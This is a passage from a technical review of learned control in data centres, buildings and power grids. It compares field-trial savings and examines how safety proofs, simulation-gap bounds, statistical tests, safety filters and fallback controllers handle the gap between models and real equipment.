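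On average, the pilot used 20% less supply-fan energy and 4% less water. Meta reports that temperatures stayed within the permitted range of 65°F to 85°F. Meta (2022) also reports that it had checked the simulator on 24 random dates in 2021 and that the simulated supply-air temperature was off by 1.3°F on average, about one-fifteenth of the width of the permitted range. A controller that stays away from the limits can tolerate an error of that size, although errors may have been larger on some days.

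A modest reduction in airflow could explain much of the energy saving. The power an ideal fan uses rises with the cube of its airflow, so a fan that moves 7% less air uses about 20% less power. Meta illustrated the change by plotting the learned setpoint against the one its old system would have chosen in the same week. This comparison is weaker evidence than a trial that switches between the two systems on alternating days, because nobody observed how the halls would have behaved under the old setpoint.

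In 2024 Meta was extending the method to its other existing data centres. Meta's *Closed loop cooling explained* (2026) says the method is no longer an experiment and gives the same pilot figures of 20% and 4%.

Zhan, whose coal-plant study was described earlier, also tested a learned controller in a data centre. In *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained a policy on operating records and ran it in closed loop on the air-cooling units of a large production data centre, for 2,000 hours in several experiments. They report a saving of 14% to 21% and no broken limits.

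The percentages from these trials refer to different things:

| Trial | Trained on | Time in control | Reported saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind, Google and Trane | Data from the plant | Alternate days for 3 months at each site | 9% and 13% of chiller-plant energy |
| Meta | Physics-based simulator | Pilot since 2021 | 20% of supply-fan energy |
| Zhan and colleagues | Operating records | 2,000 hours | 14% to 21% of cooling energy |
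| Mulayim and colleagues | Past data from the house | 1 month | 20.9% of heat-pump energy |

Zhan and colleagues estimate that cooling takes 30% to 40% of the energy in a typical data centre, so a saving of 14% to 21% on cooling is only about 4% to 8% of the total. The fans that Meta's policy controls use a smaller share than cooling as a whole.

### Power stations, water and chemicals

The coal-plant system from Zhan's earlier study is the clearest case of full-scale learned control in electricity generation, but it controls combustion in one boiler, not the grid.

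The results from water treatment are harder to judge. Smart Water Magazine describes work by Shim and colleagues (2025) on an industrial plant that makes ultrapure water by forcing it through membranes. The membranes clog, and a learned schedule set when to clean them. The magazine reports 16% lower operating costs and 140% more operating time. It is unclear whether the plant followed this schedule, and an improvement of that size could reflect a poor original schedule. The same article describes a November 2024 demonstration in which the software company AVEVA and the chipmaker NVIDIA connected a learning program to a simulator of a distillation column, which separates chemicals by boiling.

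### How many studies reach hardware

The earlier review by Wang and Hong found that 11% of studies on learned building control had tested a controller in a real building. For homes, Mulayim and colleagues found only four published field experiments before their own. Those four lasted 3, 5, 5 and 30 days. In data centres, models that predict energy use or workload are common, but *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* finds that researchers rarely connect a model's accuracy to the energy it saved.

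Studies often end with a plan for a real trial. *Reinforcement Learning Testbed for Power-Consumption Optimization* (2018) reports a 22% improvement over the built-in controller in a simulated data centre and announces an upcoming test at a real IBM data centre. Such plans can fail for many reasons, including a change of budget or a site manager's refusal. Companies have little reason to publish abandoned pilots, so nobody knows how many there have been.

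Selective publication can also inflate the average result. Suppose a controller really saves 5%, and each trial measures the saving with a standard error of 9 percentage points, about the same as in the Indiana house. If researchers publish only statistically significant savings, they will publish about one trial in twelve, and the average published saving will be about 22%. Several of the savings above are close to that. They may still be correct, and the longer trials are probably more precise, but the possible bias is a good reason to trust trials that also report complaints and broken limits.

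Trials that cover only a small part of a building often overestimate energy savings, according to *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings* (2026). If a controller lets two offices cool down, for example, heat flows in from the rooms next door, which then use more energy for heating. The building as a whole therefore saves less than the two offices do. The fine-tuning experiment in Dübendorf took place in two offices and could have this problem.

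Some published trials have failed. At the Darmstadt research factory, for example, a learned controller outperformed the old rule-based controller in simulation but not in the plant. The paper is unusually informative because it gives results for both controllers in both settings. Most papers on successful trials give results only from the real plant, which show that the controller worked but not how large its reality gap was.

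### Why slow processes came first

A heated room changes slowly. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* describes its temperature *T* by

$$C\,\frac{dT}{dt} = \frac{T_{\text{out}} - T}{R} + Q$$

where *C* is the heat that the room stores per degree, *R* is the resistance of its walls to heat flow, and *Q* is the heat supplied. Take a house in which *R* times *C* is 40 hours, at 21°C inside and −5°C outside. If a controller wrongly turns the heating off, the house takes 3.2 hours to cool by two degrees. A controller that acts every five minutes has 38 chances to correct the mistake, and the occupants have time to complain.

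Grid frequency leaves far less time. Just after a power station trips, it falls at a rate of

$$\frac{df}{dt} = -\frac{f_0}{2H}\cdot\frac{\Delta P}{S}$$

where *f*<sub>0</sub> is the normal frequency, Δ*P*/*S* is the lost share of generation, and *H* is the number of seconds for which the spinning machines' stored energy could supply their full output. On a 60-hertz grid with *H* = 4, losing 5% of generation makes the frequency fall by 0.375 hertz per second. Without any other response, it reaches 59.5 hertz in 1.3 seconds, and at about that level automatic relays in much of North America begin to disconnect customers. The Jiangsu prototype could have calculated an action in time, but with new data only every five minutes it would usually have learned of the event after it was over.

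The cooling controllers also sit above older, conventional controllers. Meta's policy chooses an airflow and the Indiana learner chose a thermostat setting, with conventional equipment making the fast adjustments needed to reach those targets. A bad setpoint wastes energy or makes a room uncomfortable, but it seldom makes the equipment unstable. An emergency grid controller, by contrast, would have to act directly on the grid's fast dynamics.

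Savings in cooling are also easier to prove than benefits in grid emergencies. DeepMind's trial with alternating days collected about 90 days of comparison at each site in three months. If a grid has two emergencies a year that suit a learned controller, collecting 90 would take 45 years, and the operator could not repeat any of them using the old controller. A data-centre company also suffers most of the harm from its own mistakes, while a grid operator's mistakes can cut off power to millions of people who never agreed to the experiment.

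The pump turbine in Vienna was fast, but its start-up is a short sequence that the researchers could repeat as often as they liked, and the machine supplied no customers.

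## Does a safety proof made on a model still hold on the real system?

A mathematical proof can cover every condition within a stated range, including rare ones, whereas a field trial covers only the conditions that occur while it runs. But the proof is about equations that model the equipment. It holds for the real equipment only if engineers know how wrong the equations can be and the controller keeps the equipment far enough from its safety limits to allow for that error.

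### What a barrier function proves

A *safety certificate* is a mathematical function or proof showing that a controlled system stays within safe limits under stated assumptions. A common kind is the *barrier function* *h*, which is positive inside the safe region, zero at its edge and negative outside. For a feeder's upper voltage limit, *h* = 1.05 − *V*. The controller must choose actions that satisfy

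$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -c\,h$$

where *c* is a positive constant. With *c* = 0.1 per second, the voltage may rise by at most 0.005 per unit per second when it is at 1.00, by at most 0.001 at 1.04, and not at all at 1.05. It can approach the limit but never cross it.

The condition depends only on the present state and action, so the proof covers any length of time and any way of reaching that state. Engineers normally check a grid controller by simulating a handful of disturbances, as Albustami, Taha and Johnson (2026), in *Power System CBFs*, point out, and this leaves all other disturbances and starting conditions unchecked. (CBFs are control barrier functions.)

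The proof works only if every state inside the limits allows at least one action that satisfies the condition. If an inverter is already at its maximum reactive output, there may be no such action, and then the proof fails even on a perfect model.

### How model error uses up the margin

Suppose the model's prediction of *dh/dt* is wrong by at most *d*. A controller that satisfies the condition on the model then guarantees only this on the real system:

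$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -c\,h - d$$

At *h* = 0 the voltage may still be rising at a rate of *d*. The right-hand side reaches zero only at *h* = −*d*/*c*, so the voltage can drift that far past the limit. *Latent Safety Filters* (Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian, 2026) gives the same margin in a more general form.

With *c* = 0.1 per second and *d* = 0.002 per unit per second, the drift is 0.02. A controller with a proof for 1.05 could let the real voltage reach 1.07. To guarantee 1.05, it must respect 1.03 on the model. The lower limit of 0.95 needs the same margin:

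| Model error *d* (per unit per second) | Margin *d*/*c* | Band the controller must respect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.95 to 1.05 |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.96 to 1.04 |
| 0.002 | 0.02 | 0.97 to 1.03 |
| 0.005 | 0.05 | exactly 1.00 |

At *d* = 0.005 only one point is left, and no real controller could hold the voltage there. With any larger error, this method can't guarantee both limits.

A larger *c* shrinks the margin. At *c* = 0.5, an error of 0.005 requires a margin of only 0.01. But the voltage may approach the limit five times as fast as at *c* = 0.1, and the controller must still be able to stop it in time. If the controller acts every *T* seconds and holds its action in between, *c* cannot exceed 1/*T*, or the voltage could cross the limit before the next action. The margin is therefore never smaller than *d* × *T*, the error that can build up between two actions. For a controller that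 acts every ten seconds, the highest possible *c* is 0.1.

Feedback can reduce the unnecessary caution caused by an inaccurate model. *Optimal Voltage Control Using Online Exponential Barrier Method* (2025) tests a controller that has an inaccurate network model but keeps adjusting its actions as it interacts with the grid. Without control, the highest voltage was 12.77 kilovolts (kV). Solving the control problem once with the inaccurate model lowered it to 12.39 kV, further than necessary, while the barrier method settled at 12.59 kV. A competing feedback method exceeded the voltage limit while adjusting, at 12.68 kV. The paper refers to physical grids, but its comparison of several controllers under identical conditions suggests that the results come from a simulation.

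### Barrier functions on grid models

A real transmission grid needs a more complicated proof than the single voltage above. When an operator changes a generator's voltage setting, the change passes through several stages of the exciter, which supplies current to the generator's magnets, before it affects the voltage. In the models that Albustami and colleagues used, the command first appears in the fourth derivative of the voltage barrier with one type of exciter and in the fifth with another. They therefore use a chain of conditions, one for each derivative. If the records list the wrong type of exciter, the certificate has the wrong structure, and adding a margin may not be enough to correct it.

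Their method combines a safety filter with *reachability analysis*. During operation, the filter changes any action that would break a limit. Before operation, reachability analysis calculates a region that contains every state the filtered system could reach from a given set of starting states, under any disturbance up to a stated size. If that region does not touch the unsafe states, the system is safe for the period analysed. If it does, the system may or may not be safe, because the region also includes states the system cannot reach.

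The researchers tested the method on two standard simulated grids, with four and ten generators. In one test on the smaller grid, all loads rose by 5% within 0.2 seconds. The filter increased the smallest margin between the voltages and a limit from about 0.007 to about 0.022 per unit. For the reachability proofs, they used a milder disturbance, a 2% rise in load over less than a second.

These are useful results for full grid equations, but several things limit what they say about a real grid:

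- **Equipment limits and switching.** The theory applies only between events such as a device reaching a hard limit or entering a dead band.
- **Control authority.** If the generators cannot adjust enough, the filter accepts a violation and tries to keep it small.
- **Coverage.** The filter could not protect the voltage at buses without a generator. On the larger grid, it also left out generator buses that started outside the permitted band.
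- **No reality gap.** The filter's equations came from the same software that simulated the grid, so the test contained no model error.

According to the researchers' own review, earlier reachability proofs for grids did not include such a filter and covered models of up to about 30 buses. ISO New England's full model has about 21,000 buses. The review also cites a barrier filter for a three-phase power converter, but that filter protects a single device rather than a network.

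A narrower guarantee can need much less knowledge of the grid. *Grid-Forming Control with Assignable Voltage Regulation Guarantees and Safety-Critical Current Limiting* (2026) uses a barrier function to keep an inverter's current below a maximum. The proof's only assumption about the grid voltage is that it stays within some bound, which is true even during faults, so wrong line data can't invalidate the proof. The proof still depends on a model of the inverter, and the guarantee protects the inverter's electronics, not the customers' voltage.

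### Measuring the gap between a model and a simulator

The margin *d*/*c* is only as good as the value of *d*. In the examples above *d* was simply given, but on a real system somebody has to find it. Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2024), in *Towards Mitigating Sim2Real Gaps*, propose a method for finding such a bound between a simple model, on which a proof is feasible, and a detailed simulator. Their *simulation-gap function* γ(*x*, *u*) limits how far the two can disagree about the next state after action *u* in state *x*. The method has five steps:

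1. Choose sample states so that every possible state lies within a distance ε of one of them.
2. From each sample, run the model and the simulator for one step with every permitted action, and record the difference.
3. Choose a formula with adjustable weights, and use optimisation to find the lowest version that lies above all the recorded differences.
4. Add an allowance for the states between the samples.
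5. Design a controller for the simple model that works under any disturbance up to γ.

The result is

$$\left|\hat f(x,u) - f(x,u)\right| \;\le\; \gamma(x,u) = q^{\top}p(x,u) + L\,\varepsilon$$

where *f* is the model's prediction and *f̂* the simulator's, *p* contains the chosen formulas and *q* their weights. The allowance *L*ε rests on the *Lipschitz assumption*, that the difference and the fitted formula cannot change by more than a fixed amount per unit of distance between states. *L* is the sum of their two rates.

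On a pendulum with two state variables, closer samples gave a tighter bound:

| Distance ε | Samples needed, relative to the first row | Largest gap in angular velocity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0110 | 1 | 0.203 |
| 0.0056 | about 4 | 0.066 |
| 0.0022 | 25 | 0.056 |

A controller designed on the simple model alone let the simulated pendulum leave its permitted range, while one designed with the gap function kept it inside, though from a smaller set of starting positions. The bound becomes needlessly large if the formulas in step 3 fit badly, so *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function* (Sangeerth and Jagtap, 2025) replaced them with a neural network.

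Both versions assume that the simulator always gives the same result for the same state and action. In *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026) tested a case where this assumption fails. They took a controller designed with the 2024 method for a small wheeled robot and ran it 1,000 times from the same start in a simulator with random variation. The robot hit an obstacle in 44 runs.

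The new version repeats every sample many times and bounds the average next state. It relies on Chebyshev's inequality. If the variance is at most *M*, the average of *N* repeats satisfies

$$P(\text{error} > \delta) \;\le\; \frac{M}{\delta^2 N}$$

For example, with *M* = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and 1,000 repeats, the probability is at most 0.4%. The researchers add δ to the gap function and add the probabilities to the risk that the bound is wrong. A controller designed this way had no collisions in 1,000 runs, and the researchers give it a guarantee of 95.95%.

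That figure applies only to the average path, which can be safe even when individual runs are not. If half of all runs peak at 1.07 per unit and half at 1.02, the average peak is 1.045, which is inside the limit. The theorem's probability also applies to one state and action at a time. A run passes through many states, so the chance that at least one of the bounds is wrong could be higher. The 1,000 runs without a collision are in some ways better evidence. By the rule of three, they put the collision rate below about 0.3% from that starting point, but both results are about the simulator, not the real system.

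### From the simulator to a grid

Write *f*\* for the real system. The error that matters for a proof on the simple model is then at most

$$|f^* - f| \;\le\; |\hat f - f| + |f^* - \hat f|$$

Simulation-gap functions measure the first term on the right. They assume that the second is small, and the 2026 paper leaves measurements against real-world data to future work. For a grid, the second term includes the incorrect plant settings, missing mechanisms and outdated records that made simulations of past disturbances differ from the recordings.

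Engineers could in principle apply the same method directly to the grid, without a simulator, but they would need samples from the whole range of states, including dangerous ones. An operator will not raise a feeder's voltage to 1.10 per unit to measure the model's error there. *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (2025), a study of safety prediction for simulated vehicles and a balancing pole, cites the scarcity of violations in real-world data as one reason to use simulators.

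Relays also violate the Lipschitz assumption. Suppose a solar plant disconnects at 1.10 per unit and the voltage then jumps by 0.02. Two states on either side of that threshold, such as 1.0999 and 1.1001, lead to quite different next states however close together they are, so no finite *L* can bound the change. The researchers estimate *L* from samples, and if all the samples lie below 1.10, the estimate will look reasonable.

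The number of samples needed grows steeply with the number of variables. Sangeerth and Jagtap took about a day and a half to collect the data and train the network for a simulated robot with two position variables and two speed commands. Sampling only 20 voltages at each node of a 13-node feeder would give 20¹³ combinations, about 8 × 10¹⁶. Collecting these at a million samples per second would take around 2,600 years, even without counting loads or device positions. Voltages at neighbouring nodes move together, so most of these combinations never occur. A method that exploited this would need far fewer samples, but it would also need a proof of which combinations can be left out.

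All of these samples also come from one network topology. When a line trips, the voltage responds differently and the old bound no longer applies. ISO New England's reduced model has about 3,400 branches, so there are about 3,400 possible single outages and 5.8 million possible pairs.

### Transferring a barrier function to a more complex system

In *On transferring safety certificates across dynamical systems*, Bousias, Stamouli and colleagues (2026) take a barrier function already proved on a simple model and adapt it to a more complex system, which may have more state variables. On a feeder, for example, the simple model might treat an inverter as responding instantly, while the complex one includes its internal delays.

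The link between the two is a *simulation function* *V*(*x*₁, *x*₂), which measures the distance between a state *x*₁ of the simple model and a state *x*₂ of the complex system. It comes with a rule for choosing the simple model's actions so that this distance shrinks. For each state *x*₂, the method finds the closest simple state, written Π(*x*₂), and defines a new barrier:

$$b_2(x_2) = b_1(\Pi(x_2)) - \varphi\big(V(\Pi(x_2), x_2)\big)$$

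Here *b*₁ is the old barrier and φ is a margin that grows with the distance. The margin must grow fast enough to satisfy

$$\varphi'(s)\,\alpha_V(s) \;\ge\; \alpha_b(\varphi(s)) + r(s)$$

for every distance *s*. The function α<sub>V</sub> describes how fast the distance shrinks, α<sub>b</sub> how fast the old barrier allows the system to approach its limit, and *r* the remaining mismatch between the two systems' motion.

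If all of these are proportional to their inputs, with rates *c*<sub>V</sub>, *c* and *c*<sub>r</sub>, the smallest margin proportional to distance is *c*<sub>r</sub>/(*c*<sub>V</sub> − *c*) times the distance. With *c* = 0.1, *c*<sub>r</sub> = 0.2 and a distance of 0.01 per unit, the margin is 0.005 if the distance shrinks at a rate of *c*<sub>V</sub> = 0.5. If *c*<sub>V</sub> is 0.15, the margin is 0.04, which is most of the room between 1.00 and 1.05. If *c*<sub>V</sub> is 0.1 or less, no margin proportional to distance works.

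During operation, a *quadratic program*, a type of optimisation that computers solve quickly, picks the permitted action closest to the policy's own:

$$u^* = \arg\min_u \lVert u - u_{\text{policy}}\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \frac{db_2}{dt} \ge -c\,b_2$$

With *b*₂ = 0.02 and *c* = 0.1, it would reduce a requested voltage rise from 0.005 to 0.002 per second and leave a rise of 0.001 per second unchanged.

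The only test used a simulated quadrotor flying between obstacles, with a freely accelerating point as the simple model. The filtered controller avoided obstacles that the nominal controller would have hit. However, the mismatch in this example is exactly zero. The closest simple state always has the quadrotor's own position and velocity, so *V* is zero and the margin φ is zero too. The test therefore shows that the quadratic program works, but not that the margin protects against model error. To use the method on a grid, engineers would need a proven bound *r* on the mismatch, so they would still face the problem of measuring the mismatch.

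### Testing a new policy on the old controller's data

Statistical methods can avoid the model by using data from the real system. In *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, Tangri and Calliess (2026) test a policy trained in simulation before it acts on the real system, using only recordings of a safe controller that already runs there.

The method reweights those recordings. Suppose the old controller raises a transformer tap in half of all cases in some state, and the new policy would do so in 80%. A recorded case in which the old controller raised the tap then counts 1.6 times. Over a whole run, the weights multiply:

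$$X = \sum_t \gamma^t \,\min(w_0 w_1 \cdots w_t,\; w_{\max})\; c_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

where *c*<sub>t</sub> is the safety cost at step *t*, for example 1 if a voltage is out of range and 0 otherwise. As long as the cap *w*<sub>max</sub> never takes effect, the average of *X* is the cost the new policy would have had over the recorded length of a run. The method adds an allowance for costs after that.

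The researchers then need an upper bound on this average that stays valid however often they look at the data. An ordinary 95% bound does not, because someone who checks it every day and stops at the first good result will be wrong more than 5% of the time. Their method works like a gambler who starts with £1 and bets on each run that the average is below the limit. If the average is at or above the limit, the bets are fair at best, so the chance of ever turning £1 into £20 is at most one in 20. The new policy goes into service only when the gambler would have reached the required sum. Later policies get smaller shares of the permitted risk, so the total risk stays bounded over any number of updates.

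This guarantee holds however bad the simulator is. A poor simulator produces policies that fail the test or need more real data to pass, but it does not make the test less reliable. No other approach described above has this property. Its premises are still demanding for a grid:

- **The old controller must vary its actions.** If it never takes an action that the new policy would take, the weight does not exist. This rules out the records of most automatic controllers.
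- **The two policies must be similar.** In the tap example, 24 decisions with a weight of 1.6 multiply to about 79,000. If the cap then takes effect, the estimated cost can be too low, which is the dangerous direction.
- **The cost is an average.** A policy can pass the test and still cause an occasional serious violation.
- **Runs must be independent, and the system must not change.** Grids operate continuously and their equipment changes. Tangri and Calliess name both as open problems.

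In three simulated benchmarks with deliberately optimistic training simulators, the method kept unsafe deployments within its permitted total risk of 10% and earned more reward than the other safe methods. It could take up to 10 million steps on the simulated "real" system in two benchmarks and up to one million in the third. A controller that acts every five minutes would take 95 years to complete 10 million steps.

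### Conformal bounds

*Conformal prediction* needs fewer assumptions about how errors arise. Suppose engineers record how far each day's highest voltage exceeded a digital twin's prediction. They sort *n* such errors and take the one at position

$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

When the model's errors have been measured on 99 days and α = 0.05, the next day's error will be no larger than the 95th smallest of them with a probability of at least 1 − α, or 95%. If that error is 0.012, a controller that keeps the predicted peak below 1.038 has at least a 95% chance of keeping the real peak below 1.05.

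*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) uses this idea to decide when a fallback controller should take over from a learned policy that might spill a bottle. It sets the threshold from recorded runs that ended in a spill. Doing the same for a grid would require records of real violations.

The guarantee requires *exchangeable* data, meaning that the new day could equally well have been any of the recorded ones. A new controller or a new solar plant breaks this condition because it takes the grid into different states.

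The probability is also an average over all the recordings that engineers might have collected. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) shows that the actual coverage varies from one set of recordings to the next. For the standard method with 99 independent days, coverage has a standard deviation of about two percentage points around 95%. Even when overall coverage is correct, most of the failures may fall on stormy days.

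Bounding rare failures again takes a lot of data. The position in the formula can't exceed *n*, so *n* must be at least 1/α − 1. A bound that fails on at most one day in 100,000 would take at least 99,999 recorded days, or about 274 years.

### When no margin is large enough

Mootz and colleagues proved that the sufficient margin all of these methods try to find doesn't exist for some systems. The controllers they study compress their measurements into a few numbers, as many neural networks do. Safety is then proved on those numbers, but the compression may have discarded information that matters.

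In one example, the discarded quantity leaves no trace in the compressed readings and grows without limit, and safety keeps falling as it grows. No safety certificate can then be based on the compressed readings alone. A monitor that receives only those readings and the controller's actions cannot detect the failure either, because a safe run and an unsafe run give it identical data.

In a simulation of a cart balancing a pole, the controller received only the pole's angle and its rate of change. These readings were the same throughout two runs, but the cart left the track at opposite ends, after 1.8 and 9.0 seconds. The model predicted the readings perfectly, so a check on its errors would have raised no alarm. According to Mootz and colleagues, the study of the spilled bottle found related failures on real hardware.

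Something similar could happen on a grid. If a controller receives five-minute average voltages, its readings would barely show a swing that repeats every four seconds, like the one in 1996, even while the swing grows. Other unmeasured quantities, such as a line's temperature, do less harm. Under a steady load, the temperature settles at a fixed level, so a finite margin can cover it.

For those milder cases, the researchers prove that real safety is at least

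$$h \;\ge\; -\left(\frac{L\gamma}{c} + D\right)$$

where γ is now the model error, *L* the steepest slope of the barrier, and *D* the largest drop in safety between real states that look the same to the controller. The first term is the earlier margin *d*/*c*. Better predictions reduce it but have no effect on *D*, which shrinks only if the readings carry more information about safety.

The researchers then trained 60 small networks to compress the cart's state. Half were also trained so that the cart's position could be recovered from the compressed numbers. With *c* = 4, 29 of these 30 position-trained networks left some room for a certificate after subtracting both margins. Of the other 30, 29 passed a basic check, but none of those left any room, although their model error was on average slightly smaller. At *c* = 1, only three of the 30 position-trained networks had any room left. These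 results are estimates from samples and do not certify any of the networks, but they suggest that an operator with few sensors on a feeder may gain more from another sensor than from a more accurate model.

### Repairing a certificate after a change

A valid certificate can also become outdated. Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, consider a system that gains a new forbidden region after deployment, such as an obstacle in a robot's path. They draw a box around the region and keep the old policy and certificate everywhere else. Inside the box, they try three repairs in order:

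1. Adjust only the last layer of the neural network that represents the certificate, which is a quick calculation.
2. Adjust the policy inside the box as well.
3. Retrain both from scratch, but only inside the box.

A final check confirms that the old and new certificates fit together wherever the system can enter or leave the box.

The local repair method always succeeded on four simulated benchmarks with five new obstacles each. The first repair took between 50 seconds and 16 minutes, and most later ones took under 90 seconds. Complete retraining usually failed to finish within two hours. When it did finish, local repair was 17.3 times faster on average. The repaired policies earned 16.2% less reward than the originals.

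On a grid, a new forbidden region might be a lower voltage limit near a damaged transformer, and repairing the certificate locally could work well in that case. But a line outage changes the equations that describe how the grid responds, possibly in every state, and Lv and colleagues assume that those equations stay the same. A repair that takes tens of seconds could also be too slow. In Spain, the second large group of plants disconnected 19 seconds after the first. An operator would probably have to prepare certificates in advance for likely outages and switch between them when a breaker opens, which works only if the control room knows which breakers are open.

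## Can the real system be protected without trusting the learned policy?

An operator can limit what a policy does without proving anything about the policy. The equipment can reject commands outside a fixed range, a *safety filter* can check each command against a model, or a simpler *fallback controller* can take over when the system nears an unsafe state. If such protection were perfect, a badly transferred policy could waste energy but do no serious harm. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* makes a claim almost this strong, describing safety enforced this way as independent of the policy's quality.

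### Limits on commands

Without a limit on its actions, an inverter whose real feeder responds 2.2 times as strongly as the simulated one overshoots with every correction and makes the voltage error 20% larger. If a fixed limit stops it from moving the voltage by more than 0.02 per unit in one step, an error of 0.03 falls to 0.01 and then alternates between −0.01 and 0.01. The limit doesn't fix the policy, but it keeps the voltage well inside the band.

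A limit on each step does not stop a policy that keeps pushing in the same direction, for example because a meter is stuck. Stopping it requires a second limit, on the inverter's total reactive output. To set that limit, an engineer has to know how much a given output changes the voltage. On this feeder, an output that changes the simulated voltage by 0.03 changes the real voltage by 0.066.

Operators can also approve each command. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with partners in six other countries, advises owners to limit AI's active control of equipment when no human is involved, and warns that problems can escalate before operators notice them. Approval is feasible for a controller that acts every five minutes, or 288 times a day. It would have been too slow in Spain, where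 22 seconds passed between the first large disconnection and the loss of synchronism. Even at five-minute intervals, if one proposal in 1,000 is bad, an operator sees a bad one only every three or four days and may have stopped looking closely by then.

Protection relays act on local measurements, so they don't depend on the policy or its model. They can protect a transformer even when everyone has misjudged the policy. But they do this by disconnecting equipment, which may leave the rest of the grid worse off.

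### One decision of a safety filter

The shielded controller that Gitesh Malik describes in the runtime-shielding paper has a simple filter. It runs in Grid2Op, a simulator for controllers that operate transmission grids. One decision goes as follows:

1. The controller reads each line's loading, the generators' output, the demand and the topology.
2. The learned policy proposes an action. It can disconnect one line, which redirects power through the others, or do nothing.
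3. The filter simulates the grid one step ahead with that action and calculates each line's loading, meaning its flow divided by its limit.
4. It compares the highest loading with a threshold of 0.98.
5. If the loading is within the threshold, the controller carries out the action. Otherwise it vetoes the action and does nothing.
6. It records any veto.

Suppose an outage has pushed the load on one line to 1.02 times its limit, and the policy proposes a disconnection that would raise it to 1.06. The filter blocks the disconnection, but the line stays overloaded. Step 5 therefore guarantees safety only when doing nothing is safe.

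A filter can look for a better action instead. During training, Akter and Nazaripouya ran a power-flow calculation to check each action before applying it. If a voltage would leave the band, their program tried switching a capacitor, then adjusting a battery's reactive power, then its real power. It calculated each battery adjustment by dividing the voltage error by the voltage's estimated sensitivity to that type of power. They switched this correction off for the final simulated tests, and the policy still kept every voltage in the band. Training with a filter can therefore make the policy less dependent on it later.

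### The shielded controller's results

Malik tested the controller on a 14-bus grid with a forced line outage. The figures are averages over 20 runs of up to 200 steps each. The "two-level" policy chooses a goal for the topology, and a separate layer checks the goal and carries it out.

| Controller | Steps survived | Peak line loading | Vetoes per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learned policy, no filter | 50.35 | 1.21 | 0 |
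| Ordinary learned policy with filter | 158 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
| Two-level policy with filter | 200 | 0.85 | 0.25 |

The filter tripled the ordinary policy's survival time, but lines still became overloaded and at least some runs ended early. The two-level policy did much better, and the filter intervened only once in every four runs. Safety in this test therefore depended heavily on the policy's quality.

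The results are less favourable to the filter on a larger grid with 59 lines, where the policies were tested without retraining. All the variants survived all 200 steps, including the ordinary policy without a filter. Its peak loading was 0.88, compared with 0.87 for the two-level policy with a filter. The comparison also lacks a controller that always does nothing. The policies could only disconnect a line or do nothing, so a policy with few vetoes may simply have seldom acted.

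None of this ran on real equipment. The filter also used the simulator's own grid model, so the tests never covered a grid that differed from that model. Malik acknowledges that a real grid would need a fast, reliable substitute for the model or more conservative approximations.

### DCVerse: a twin that screens cooling commands

*Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more elaborate filter for data-centre cooling. The researchers, from Nanyang Technological University in Singapore and the Chinese company Alibaba, train a collection of different policies on a digital twin. During operation, the system updates the twin with live measurements and collects proposed actions from several policies. It tests each action on the twin, replaces any unsafe one with the nearest safe action, and then picks the best. An engineer can approve, change or reject that action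 before the plant carries it out.

In the case study, a learned policy that controlled only the air-handling units used 3.08% less energy than a conventional rule-based strategy, and one that also set the chilled-water temperature used 4.09% less. Server inlet air stayed between 18°C and 27°C, and humidity between 30% and 60%, as the service agreement required.

These are simulated savings from the twin, which the researchers calibrated with records from a real data centre. They did not report running the policies in that data centre. They also screened whole policies and did not report how often the action-by-action check would have intervened.

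The twin's average errors ranged from 0.50% for the temperature of returning chilled water to 2.89% for pump power. The error for the whole cooling plant's power was 1.86%, larger than the difference between the two learned policies. Some of that error may cancel in the comparison, because all the strategies ran on the same twin. However, the second policy saved energy by making the chillers work harder so that the pumps could work less, and an error in modeling either could change the net saving. The published accuracy figures also leave out server inlet temperature and humidity, which is a bigger concern for safety because the filter has to keep those two quantities within limits.

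### Switching to a fallback controller

The Simplex architecture lets the learned policy control the system until a monitor detects danger, then switches to a fallback controller. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) cites a system that stops aircraft from flying into the ground, whose fallback is a fixed manoeuvre of rolling and then pulling up. The fallback can perform worse than the policy in normal operation, but *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) stresses that it must stabilise the system.

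*A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids* (Damare, Roy and colleagues, 2022) presents such a system for a microgrid, a small power network that can run separately from the main grid. A neural network controls a solar inverter's voltage. The fallback is a *droop controller*, a conventional rule that adjusts voltage in proportion to reactive power.

The monitor has to switch while the state is still *recoverable*, meaning that the fallback could keep the system safe from there on. The researchers used a barrier function *h* to prove which states qualify. For each command *u* in state *x*, the monitor predicts the barrier's value one control period ahead and switches if

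$$\hat h(x,u) - \lambda(u) \le 0$$

where λ is the largest possible error of the approximation used for the prediction. It also switches if a variable could leave its permitted range within that period. Note that λ covers only the mathematical approximation. If the equations describe the wrong inverter, λ does not include that error.

To test the monitor, Damare and colleagues replaced the neural network with a dummy controller that kept raising the voltage. The monitor switched at 0.4921 kV on average, about three control periods (9 milliseconds) before the voltage would have exceeded the 0.4944 kV limit. Switching this late lets the learned controller stay in use for as long as possible, but another 10 milliseconds of delay would have used up the margin.

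The neural network was also faster than the fallback. With only the solar plant connected, it brought the voltage to its target in 67.5 milliseconds on average, compared with 102.3 for the fallback. The monitor never intervened in those runs. The microgrid was a real-time simulation, and its voltages differed by no more than 0.21% from those predicted by the equations used in the proof. The two models agree closely, but this comparison did not test either against a working microgrid.

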